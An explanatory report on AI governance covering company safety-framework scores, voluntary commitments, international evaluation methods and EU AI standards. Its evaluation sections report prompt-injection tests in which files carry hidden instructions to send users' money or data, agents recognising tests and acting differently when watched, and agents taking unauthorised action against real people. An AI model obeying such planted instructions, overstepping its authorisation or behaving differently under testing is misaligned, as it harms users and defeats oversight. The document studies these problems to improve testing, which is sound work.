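3. Risk modelling counts for the other 40%. Here OpenAI scored 25% for publishing risk models (weight 40%), 8.5% for its method (40%) and 25% for outside validation (20%). That makes 10 + 3.4 + 5 = 18.4%.

The group score is therefore 0.4 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18.4 = 25 + 0 + 7.4 = 32.4%. Averaging it with OpenAI's other three group scores gives (32.4 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4, or about 33%.

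By the same arithmetic, one different judgement could have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. If the reviewers had given OpenAI 75% rather than 50% for explaining what it left out, its overall score would have risen by 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 25, or 1.25 points. Anthropic's published lead is one point, which is too small to justify choosing one company over the other. But no single judgement could close the gap between either of them and Cohere.

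#### Strong and weak areas

The companies did best at describing how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. Some also made strong individual commitments. Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards, and OpenAI stated that its board may reverse management's decisions.

The companies did worst at looking for dangers they had not already listed, with nine scoring zero and the other three at most 10%. None stated the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None scored above 10% for setting numerical standards that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as allowing fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them to succeed. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control,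 where most companies described research they hoped to do.

Two gaps matter especially for checking commitments. All twelve companies scored zero on a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and seven scored 10% or less on how often they test. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, but at its recent pace METR's time horizon more than triples in that time. Naver promised a test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

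#### Whether the benchmark fits AI

One objection to these scores is that nuclear power and aviation are the wrong models. Engineers in those industries have learned from decades of accidents and near misses, and they know fairly well how a reactor or a wing fails. Nobody has comparable data on AI, so a company told to set a numerical risk tolerance may make up the number. Rigid commitments could also force a company to follow a rule that has turned out to be mistaken.

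Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field and call their benchmark aspirational. They use it anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, and because some harms from AI could be irreversible, which rules out learning from accidents as airlines did. They also point out that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

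That last reply works well for governance, where the combined best score is 75%. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and a company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint them. The reply works less well for risk analysis, where even the combined best score is only 39% and the objection that some of the methods do not exist yet may be right. The 54% is also slightly too generous. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and a company that is far from building a dangerous model can easily promise a great deal.

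The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do better or worse in practice. A framework can also score well even if its threshold is too high to catch anything. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the study discloses this. Other graders also weigh research and published test results, which changes the order. The Future of Life Institute, for example, rated Google DeepMind above Meta. The scores also predate Anthropic dropping the pause commitment from its framework, so they do not describe the company's current policy.

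### The New Delhi commitments

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems and to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and India's Sarvam AI among the signatories, and Greater Kashmir adds the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

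Neither commitment covers severe risks, so a company could keep both while releasing a model that helps people build biological weapons. Fortune still described them as "a pair of safety commitments". That label partly fits the second, on multilingual evaluation, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. Testers will find that weakness only if they test safeguards as well as fluency. Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* calls the multilingual commitment "a massive step forward" for speakers of languages developers have neglected, but notes that it is not binding.

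The promise to publish usage data is easier to check than most of the Seoul text. A labour ministry could see within a year whether a company had released anything, but it would be much harder to tell whether the data were representative, because the company chooses which conversations to count and how to group them. Ministries that want to compare companies should first agree with the companies on a common list of occupations and tasks.

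### Promises to the White House

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from companies without a summit. Fifteen companies made them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The administration called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The page that records Apple's commitment is now in an archive of the Biden White House website, which nobody updates. Officials who want commitments to outlast an election should give the record to an institution that will still exist afterwards, such as a standards agency or a university.

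On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being his administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

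The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and one of Elon Musk's businesses. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names that business as xAI, while later reports name SpaceX. An auditor will need to know which systems and which company's board the promise covers. Amazon and Microsoft signed at Seoul but are not among the six.

The September text contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five deadlines, which appear in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

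| Deadline | What each company will do | What an outsider could check the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names its head and size |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company or the auditor confirms it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
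| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to get an independent committee of the board to meet and check compliance | Whether the company says it met |

These promises are better than the Seoul ones in that each has a named actor and a date only weeks away. They also go beyond what most of the six had written in their own frameworks. Anthropic had scored 75% on the use of external auditors and OpenAI 50%, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each scored 10% and Nvidia zero. Only OpenAI had scored more than 25% for a board committee that oversees risk.

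However, the companies have promised only to hire auditors, not to pass an audit. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The deadline for hiring them also falls a month before the deadline for the internal standards they might check against. An audit can also be narrow. Anthropic's framework limited its roughly yearly outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer can confirm that the company ran its tests and wrote its reports, but not that the model is safe enough to release.

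The administration has some leverage even without a law. In October its task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A company that sells to the government may take that warning seriously. But this pressure works only while officials keep asking, and the public cannot see what the officials were told.

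### Getting a better promise

An official drafting the next set of commitments can start with what companies have already published. G42, for example, promised annual outside audits, and Anthropic promised staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report breaches. If one developer does something, its rivals will struggle to call it impractical. The most persuasive precedents come from leading developers, because they have the most to lose by keeping such promises.

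Companies will still worry about competitors, so a commitment could let a company relax a safeguard if a rival has done so, provided it announces the change within seven days and names both the rival and the safeguard. This gives up some protection, but outsiders can see that the standard is falling and which company lowered it first.

The Accord's promise to hire an auditor would be much easier to check if it read something like this:

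> By 30 June 2027, the auditor will publish a report on whether the company ran every test that its framework requires for each model released since 1 January. The company may remove only trade secrets and dangerous details, and the auditor will state how much the company removed.

Even with that wording, an auditor could not tell whether the company would hold back a profitable model without seeing its actual decisions. A company could agree to send the auditor a dated record whenever a model comes near a threshold, with the test results, the names of those who decided and any objections from staff. It would have to send the record before the release, so that nobody could rewrite the reasons after something had gone wrong.

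## Testing models so that countries can compare results

An auditor may confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but governments also need to know whether other testers would get the same results. Much of the work of finding out falls to AI safety institutes. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website, counts 11 jurisdictions with such an institute or a similar body. If each institute designs its tests alone, one may judge a model safe and another judge it dangerous only because their tests differ.

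### What institutes have to agree on

Suppose two institutes want to know whether a model can break into computer systems. The first tests for the most that an expert attacker could get out of it. Its testers switch off the safeguards, try many prompts and count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The second tests for what an ordinary user would get, so its testers leave the safeguards on and report the average success rate. The first score will probably be much higher, and both may be correct. The institutes therefore have to agree first on which question to test.

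| Choice | What to agree on | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which ability to measure, and whether best or typical performance matters | Two different abilities get the same name |
| Tasks | Which tasks, in which version, and which faulty ones to drop | One institute has an easier set |
| Tools and prompts | Instructions, software, internet access, limits on length, safeguards on or off | The model fails for lack of a tool |
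| Attempts | How often the model tries each task, and how random its answers may be | Luck looks like a difference in ability |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and who or what does the grading | A lenient grader makes a model look safer or more capable |
| Reporting | Model version, settings, number of tasks, margin of error | Nobody can trace the cause of a disagreement |

### The joint exercises

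Members of the Network have worked out many of these details by testing models together. In their second exercise, they examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Testers often use one model to grade another's answers, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends trying several graders, wordings and prompt languages before relying on any of them.

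The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Nine of the Network's ten members took part, all except the United States. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that they aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models, so *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models only by letters. Agents have since improved so much that the scores are a poor guide to current agents' abilities, but the methodological problems remain.

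#### Fraud and leaks of sensitive information

Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money. Some users asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Other requests were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger, and the agent had to ignore that instruction. In the leakage tests, some requests were vague, such as one to send information to a contact who shared a name with others, and the agent had to ask for clarification or find a safe way to finish.

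Fluent speakers from the institutes then judged the full record of each agent's actions. Model A, a large model whose weights are not public, passed 33 to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B, a smaller model with public weights, passed 14 to 35%. Each agent tried each task only once per language, so small differences, such as two percentage points (about three tasks), mean little.

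A high pass rate did not always mean that an agent was careful. On the leakage tasks, Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the agent was worse at carrying out hidden instructions in Farsi. If so, it would become less safe as its Farsi improved. Testers can check for this by also recording whether an agent could have completed the harmful task if it had tried.

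The choice of grader also made a large difference. Two other models graded the same records, and Seah and colleagues compared their verdicts with the human ones. One model disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. The models were usually too lenient, for example classing a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human judges. An institute that relied on machine grading would usually have reported a safer agent than one that relied on people, from the same behaviour.

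The human judges also disagreed, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Translation errors added more noise to the results. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed and the agent could not finish. The published figures also need checking, because Model A's pass rate in English is 57% in the Canadian team's chapter and 60% in the French team's.

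#### Cybersecurity

Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two openly released models "capture the flag" puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. They used 79 puzzles from a collection called Intercode and 40 harder ones from another called Cybench. The agents tried each puzzle ten times under standard conditions, and then the testers changed one setting at a time.

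| What the testers varied | Effect |
|---|---|
| Collection of puzzles | The largest effect; in one set of runs Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench |
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F changed little |
| Limit on the amount of text, doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments) | Almost no extra successes |
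| Instructions, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools, with one removed at a time | Little effect overall, because the agents found workarounds |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off |

In their summary, Seah and colleagues attribute the decline at high temperatures to Model F, but this looks like a mistake because their detailed results describe it for Model E. They suspect that the two models reacted differently because other settings already limited the randomness of Model F's output. Two institutes that both report "temperature 1.0" may therefore be running different tests.

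Some agents failed because of faults in the test itself. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agent could not download a file that opened in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's. A more capable agent might have found a way around them, but an institute with working files and internet access could have reported higher scores for the same models.

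### A worked example: one model, two verdicts

Suppose two institutes each run the same model once on the same 50 tasks, having agreed that a model needs stronger safeguards if it succeeds on 40% or more of them. The first institute records 15 successes (30%) and clears the model, while the second records 22 (44%) and concludes that the model needs stronger safeguards.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 44% for the first result and from about 31 to 58% for the second. Both intervals contain the 40% threshold, so neither institute has shown which side of it the model is on. The institutes would have agreed if both had reported "undecided", or if unclear results counted as over the threshold.

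More attempts could settle part of the question. The institutes recorded 37 successes in 100 attempts between them, so suppose the model's true average on these tasks is 37%. Say it always solves 8 of the tasks, never solves 21 and solves the other 21 half the time. Only the last 21 vary from run to run, so the standard deviation of the number of successes is √(21 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.3. In 95% of runs, the model would therefore score between about 14 and 23, which includes both institutes' results.

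If the institutes run each task *k* times and average the results, this source of error shrinks by a factor of √*k*. The table shows the range in which 95% of results would fall.

| Attempts per task | If both institutes use these 50 tasks | If each institute draws its own 50 similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28–46% | 24–50% |
| 5 | 33–41% | 26–48% |
| 10 | 34–40% | 27–47% |
| 100 | 36–38% | 27–47% |

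With ten attempts per task, both institutes would almost always find that the model scores just under 40% on these tasks. But the 50 tasks are a sample of the many more that the institutes could have chosen, and another 50 might be easier or harder. Repeating the same tasks cannot remove that uncertainty. An institute that can run 500 attempts would do better to give the model 500 different tasks once each, which would narrow the range in the last column to about 33–41%. To get within 3 percentage points of the true rate, it would need about 1,000 tasks.

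Repeating each task helps two institutes find out why their results differ. If they made ten attempts at each task and still got 30% and 44%, they could practically rule out chance, because it would rarely cause a gap of more than 4 points. They should then compare their prompts, tools and graders.

They also need to agree on how to combine the attempts. If one success in ten attempts is enough, this model solves 29 of the 50 tasks, or 58%, which is well over the threshold. If the average counts, it scores 37%, which is under the threshold. In the third joint exercise, about half of the Intercode puzzles produced both successes and failures over ten attempts, so the choice matters in practice. An average is suited to measuring reliability, but one success in ten is the better measure if an attacker can easily keep trying.

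### The practices agreed in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, coordinates the Network. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members published a list of practices on which they agreed, which appears in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- State the purpose of an evaluation before designing or running it.
- Publish the methods and the reasons for them, so that others can repeat the work.
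- Decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and choose the settings to match.
- Check the quality of results even when resources are short, for instance by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately, including how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.
- Write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them, without leaving out technical detail.
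- Give margins of error, and make the set-up resemble real use.
- Consider how models perform in other languages and cultures.

Two institutes could follow all eight practices and still reach the two verdicts in the example, because the list does not specify how many tasks or attempts to use, or who should grade them. The list is more useful for judging whether a single report is good enough to compare with another. A report without margins of error, for example, is not good enough.

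Members had not agreed on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also had not settled what to test first when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how uniform report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

By July 2026 some members had published their own answers, which the UK AI Security Institute summarises. The French institute recommends asking which decision a result will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with quick tests. The Canadian institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, favours publishing as much as possible but would withhold material such as chemical-weapons datasets and methods for getting round safeguards. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems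 (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing complete applications because those are what people use. Singapore AISI had already worked with South Korea to test whether agents leak data in customer service and office work.

#### The first guidance document

The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance in the same month. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is much more specific than the February list. It says evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may use different prompts to find out the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Evaluators should also record which company's servers ran the model, because some providers run compressed versions that perform worse. Anyone comparing two results should check this early, since both reports may give the same model name.

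Testers who keep improving their prompts on the same tasks that they use for the final score may end up with prompts that work well only on those tasks. NAAIMES therefore recommends setting aside two to five tasks for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for improving the prompts and 20–30% for the final score. With 50 tasks, that could mean 3, 35 and 12. If the model then solved 5 of the last 12, its score would be 42%, with a confidence interval from about 19 to 68%. Because this interval is so wide, an institute that needs a verdict near a threshold should start with far more than 50 tasks.

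The guidance covers automated model tests that evaluators take from elsewhere. It excludes tests of agents and safeguards, as well as experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. Those experiments are the most direct way to check the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks that depend on how much a model helps someone build a weapon ("uplift"). The guidance therefore makes results more comparable for the cheapest tests first, and institutes still have to agree on methods for many of the most important ones. Members plan to work on agents next.

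### Why "safety" disappeared from the names

In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American institute dropped "Safety" from its own. The Network also removed the word from its name that December. The UK government said the Network made the change in response to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move towards rigorous, comparable methods and away from a "narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks".

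There is also evidence that the purpose has narrowed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American institute, CAISI, wants the Network's practices to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims do not include preventing severe harm. The American title also limits the February practices to "automated evaluations", while the British one refers to "AI evaluations" in general. Both governments now emphasise measurement, and the British institute presents it as a basis for trust in AI and wider adoption.

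Better measurement partly serves both purposes, because a bank choosing a chatbot and a government worried about cyberattacks both need sound statistics and honest reporting. But the bank has no reason to pay for a test of whether the model helps people make a virus, so someone with a public mandate has to ask for it. The British institute still tests models for misuse, and the American one still has a mandate to improve the security of AI systems, so their new names are weak evidence that they have abandoned their old work. A better indication will be whether the Network's next guidance documents cover safeguards and dangerous behaviour or only the abilities that customers want to compare.

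### When a model behaves differently outside the test

Even if two institutes get the same results, both may be wrong about how a model behaves in ordinary use. One reason is that models sometimes recognise tests, a problem the International AI Safety Report also describes. In the third joint exercise, an agent invented a false identity and filled in an application for a US Social Security number, then added that people should use such "simulations" responsibly. Seah and colleagues noticed at least two cases of such awareness for Model A in English and five for Model B.

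Remarks like these at least alert the testers. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and NAAIMES describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open research problem. It asks evaluators to report any awareness a model expresses and to discuss how it might have affected the results. Two institutes should also compare how realistic their set-ups are, since an agent may recognise one as a test but not the other.

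The tools a model can use during a test can make its score too low or too high. In the joint exercise, a simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept the site's usual search commands, so agents failed when they used commands that would have worked on the real site. Models can also score too highly, for example by finding the answers online. Cutting off internet access is one remedy, but it makes the test less like real use.

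More realistic test conditions also create dangers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in July 2026, agents in a British cybersecurity test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Access to the models

Institutes need to test the same version of a model to compare results, and they need it early to warn anyone before its release. Britain's institute has no legal power to demand such access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only new legislation could change this. The American institute also depends on developers' cooperation, through voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

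According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave as a reason that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

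Both companies had released new models on 22 September, two days before the request became public. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the reported lack of access to these models the institute's second blow that month. Testers can still examine a model after its release, but by then any dangerous ability they find is already available to users.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the US administration had withdrawn its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the restriction lasted 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. They recommend that it put more effort into helping British testing companies and researching verification, where it depends less on early access.

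Comparable testing methods can partly make up for a lack of access to a model. If the American institute had a model that the British one could not get, it could run the British tasks under an agreed protocol and share the records. British testers could then check the grading and calculate the margin of error themselves. They would still have to trust the American institute to use the right version of the model and send every record. The US government could also refuse to share the results, just as it had asked the companies to withhold the models.

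## Writing a technical standard

Two institutes that agree on a testing protocol can change it a month later, and nobody else has to follow it. A technical standard reaches further but takes much longer to write. The Network's institutes had to agree on their guidance only among themselves, while a standards committee has to satisfy companies, consumer groups, trade unions and the national bodies that vote on the result.

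### From proposal to revision

The stages are much the same at ISO and IEC as at CEN and CENELEC.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone suggests a subject and scope; in Europe this may be the Commission | National standards bodies | Persuade a national body that a standard is missing |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text | The experts, by consensus | Join the group and write clauses |
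| Public enquiry | Anyone may comment on the full draft | National bodies, which collect the comments and vote | Send replacement wording with evidence |
| Formal vote | Members accept or reject the final text | National bodies | Very little, except brief the national body |
| Publication | National bodies adopt the standard and sell copies | Nobody; members have to adopt it unaltered | Try it out and publish the results |
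| Revision | The committee corrects or updates the text | National bodies | Show which clauses failed in practice |

Countries, rather than individual experts, vote on standards. Each national body settles its position in a committee at home, so an engineer who loses an argument in the working group may still win it through her country's vote. At ISO and IEC, a draft passes the enquiry stage if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. European standards bodies give larger countries' votes more weight. "Consensus" does not require unanimity, only that no important party sustains an objection.

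#### Getting a finding into the text

In Europe, experts apply to join through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards. Taking part requires time and travel. One EU-backed fellowship programme, StandICT.eu, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts, or roughly €8,000 each. That covers some weeks of work, but a standard can take three years.

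A researcher with less time can comment during the public enquiry. Suppose she wants to use the finding from the Network's third joint exercise that models often grade test results differently from people. If she only cites the study, the committee has to work out what to do about it. A better comment identifies the clause, explains the problem in two sentences and supplies the wording:

> Where a provider uses an AI model to grade test results, people shall grade a random sample of at least 200 of them, and the provider shall report how often their grades differ from the model's.

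In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. The difference matters in the EU because a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, as the Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The comment's sample size of 200 also gives the committee a number to negotiate. If the true rate of disagreement is 20%, a sample of 200 measures it to within about 5.5 percentage points. Members who find that too expensive can ask for 100 without rejecting the proposal.

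### What a management standard can and cannot show

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. A test standard would instead specify how to measure something about a system, such as how much it helps a novice with laboratory work. A performance standard would set the result the system must achieve.

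Management standards came sooner partly because committees had a template. ISO has shared wording for all its management standards, and the 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for the AI Act, took many of its definitions from that wording. The same management procedures can also suit a bank and a hospital, whereas the right accuracy test for a credit model is useless for a brain scanner. The JRC doubts that a standard can prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and wants standards to set rules for choosing them. Commercial interests probably mattered too, because competitors can easily agree that everyone needs a testing plan, but a pass mark might keep one of their products off the market.

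An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives little information about a particular model. Suppose two certified developers each have a written procedure for testing whether their models can attack computer networks. One uses 20 easy puzzles and releases any model that solves fewer than 18. The other uses 500 realistic tasks and adds safeguards once a model solves 50. An auditor who checks that each company followed its own procedure may well approve both, and a government that sees only the certificates cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

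Evidence about management is still useful. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the aircraft passed tests. They criticise much of the work on frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the finished model. A management standard can at least make a company record its earlier decisions so that others can examine them.

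#### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for the EU

European committees prefer to adopt international standards where they can. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and ruled it unsuitable, finding that the standard and the law have different aims and different concepts of risk. International AI standards tend to focus on risks to the organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that wrongly rejects older applicants may pose little risk to the company that sells it, especially if nobody notices, but it seriously harms the applicants.

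### EN 18286, from request to Official Journal

The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. The work went to JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021. The early dates in the table come from the committee's presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
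| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act | 0 |
| April 2025 | First deadline passes without them | 23 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | New request, with a deadline of August 2026 | About 24 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures; the draft of EN 18286 is ready for public enquiry | 29 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 | 41 |

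The citation now gives providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records the citation as Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had called the text "the first harmonized European standard" for the AI Act in July, but the standard had no special legal effect until the citation three months later.

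The committee told the Council that the standards were delayed because the subject was technically complex and new, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The JRC had noticed in 2024 that members were struggling even to agree on which documents to write and what each should cover. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

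#### What the standard requires

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the opening pages of the October 2025 draft. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with every AI Act requirement that applies to a provider. The provider has to work out which rules apply, plan how to meet them, and assign responsibility to named people. It also needs procedures for designing and testing its systems, managing data and suppliers, controlling changes, monitoring systems after sale, and reporting serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system may affect, and another lists the legal duties the standard is meant to cover.

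The draft's contents list suggests how little such a standard can settle about a system's behaviour. The clause on verification and validation, which covers checking that a system works, starts on page 32 and ends by page 33. The draft also relied on a companion standard on risk management, EN 18228, for further information about fundamental rights, which was then only a working draft.

EN 18286 is an awkward fit for the Commission's checklist. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it, but the draft has clauses called "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission cited the standard anyway, which is reasonable because Article 17 regulates the company. Still, the mismatch shows how different a quality management standard is from the product standards that the European system usually produces,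 for things like toys and lifts.

### Urgency against consensus

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the delayed AI standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without a formal vote if it passed its public enquiry, in which case the committee would deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version.

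EN 18286 was the first standard to appear after the decision, but it may not have skipped the vote. Its CEN catalogue entry lists "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" as a completed stage, dated 11 June 2026. Either members voted, or the document was moved through that stage in the catalogue without a vote. The claim that nobody voted on EN 18286 therefore needs checking before it is repeated. National bodies did give their views on the draft at the enquiry.

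ISO also allows a committee to go straight from a successful enquiry to publication if it makes no technical changes to the draft. The problem with the fast track here is that the committee can leave useful comments until after publication. Suppose a hospital engineer points out during the enquiry that a required test gives false results on scans from older machines. The committee can publish the faulty test and correct it later. Until then, a provider can follow the standard, benefit from the presumption of conformity and sell a system that fails on those scans.

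The small drafting group is a similar concern, because a consumer organisation with one part-time expert may have little influence over a text that arrives nearly finished, even if it can still comment. But large groups with many newcomers were one reason for the delay, and a few experienced people can probably fix a badly structured draft much faster.

CEN-CENELEC defend the measures as exceptional and temporary. They point out that the working groups still see every draft, that the enquiry stays open to everyone, and that they consulted the organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups. The Commission can also later refuse to cite a standard, and after a citation the European Parliament or a member state can object formally. These safeguards help most when a standard contradicts the law. They help less with the faulty scan test, because the Commission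 says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

The case for hurrying was strong in October 2025, because duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 and companies would have had to meet them without any standards. Legislators have since postponed those duties. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delayed standards as one reason why compliance had become harder than expected. With more time, the committee could sort the comments on the remaining drafts into errors and improvements, correct the errors before publication, and leave the improvements for the next version.

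### Who sits on the committees

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards and that the Commission has a duty to make the process open. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards.

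The complainant asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to its own expert groups.

The European Commission replied in February 2026. It argued mainly that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgments do not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing those documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations that sell their standards. The Commission also said it did not hold the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identities and employers.

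The Commission addressed the balance of interests by citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission added that industry has to be involved because it has the technical knowledge and will use the standards. The working group on quality management and risk management is convened by someone from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. All three organisations receive EU money for their work on standards in general, from about €366,000 a year for the trade union confederation to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards.

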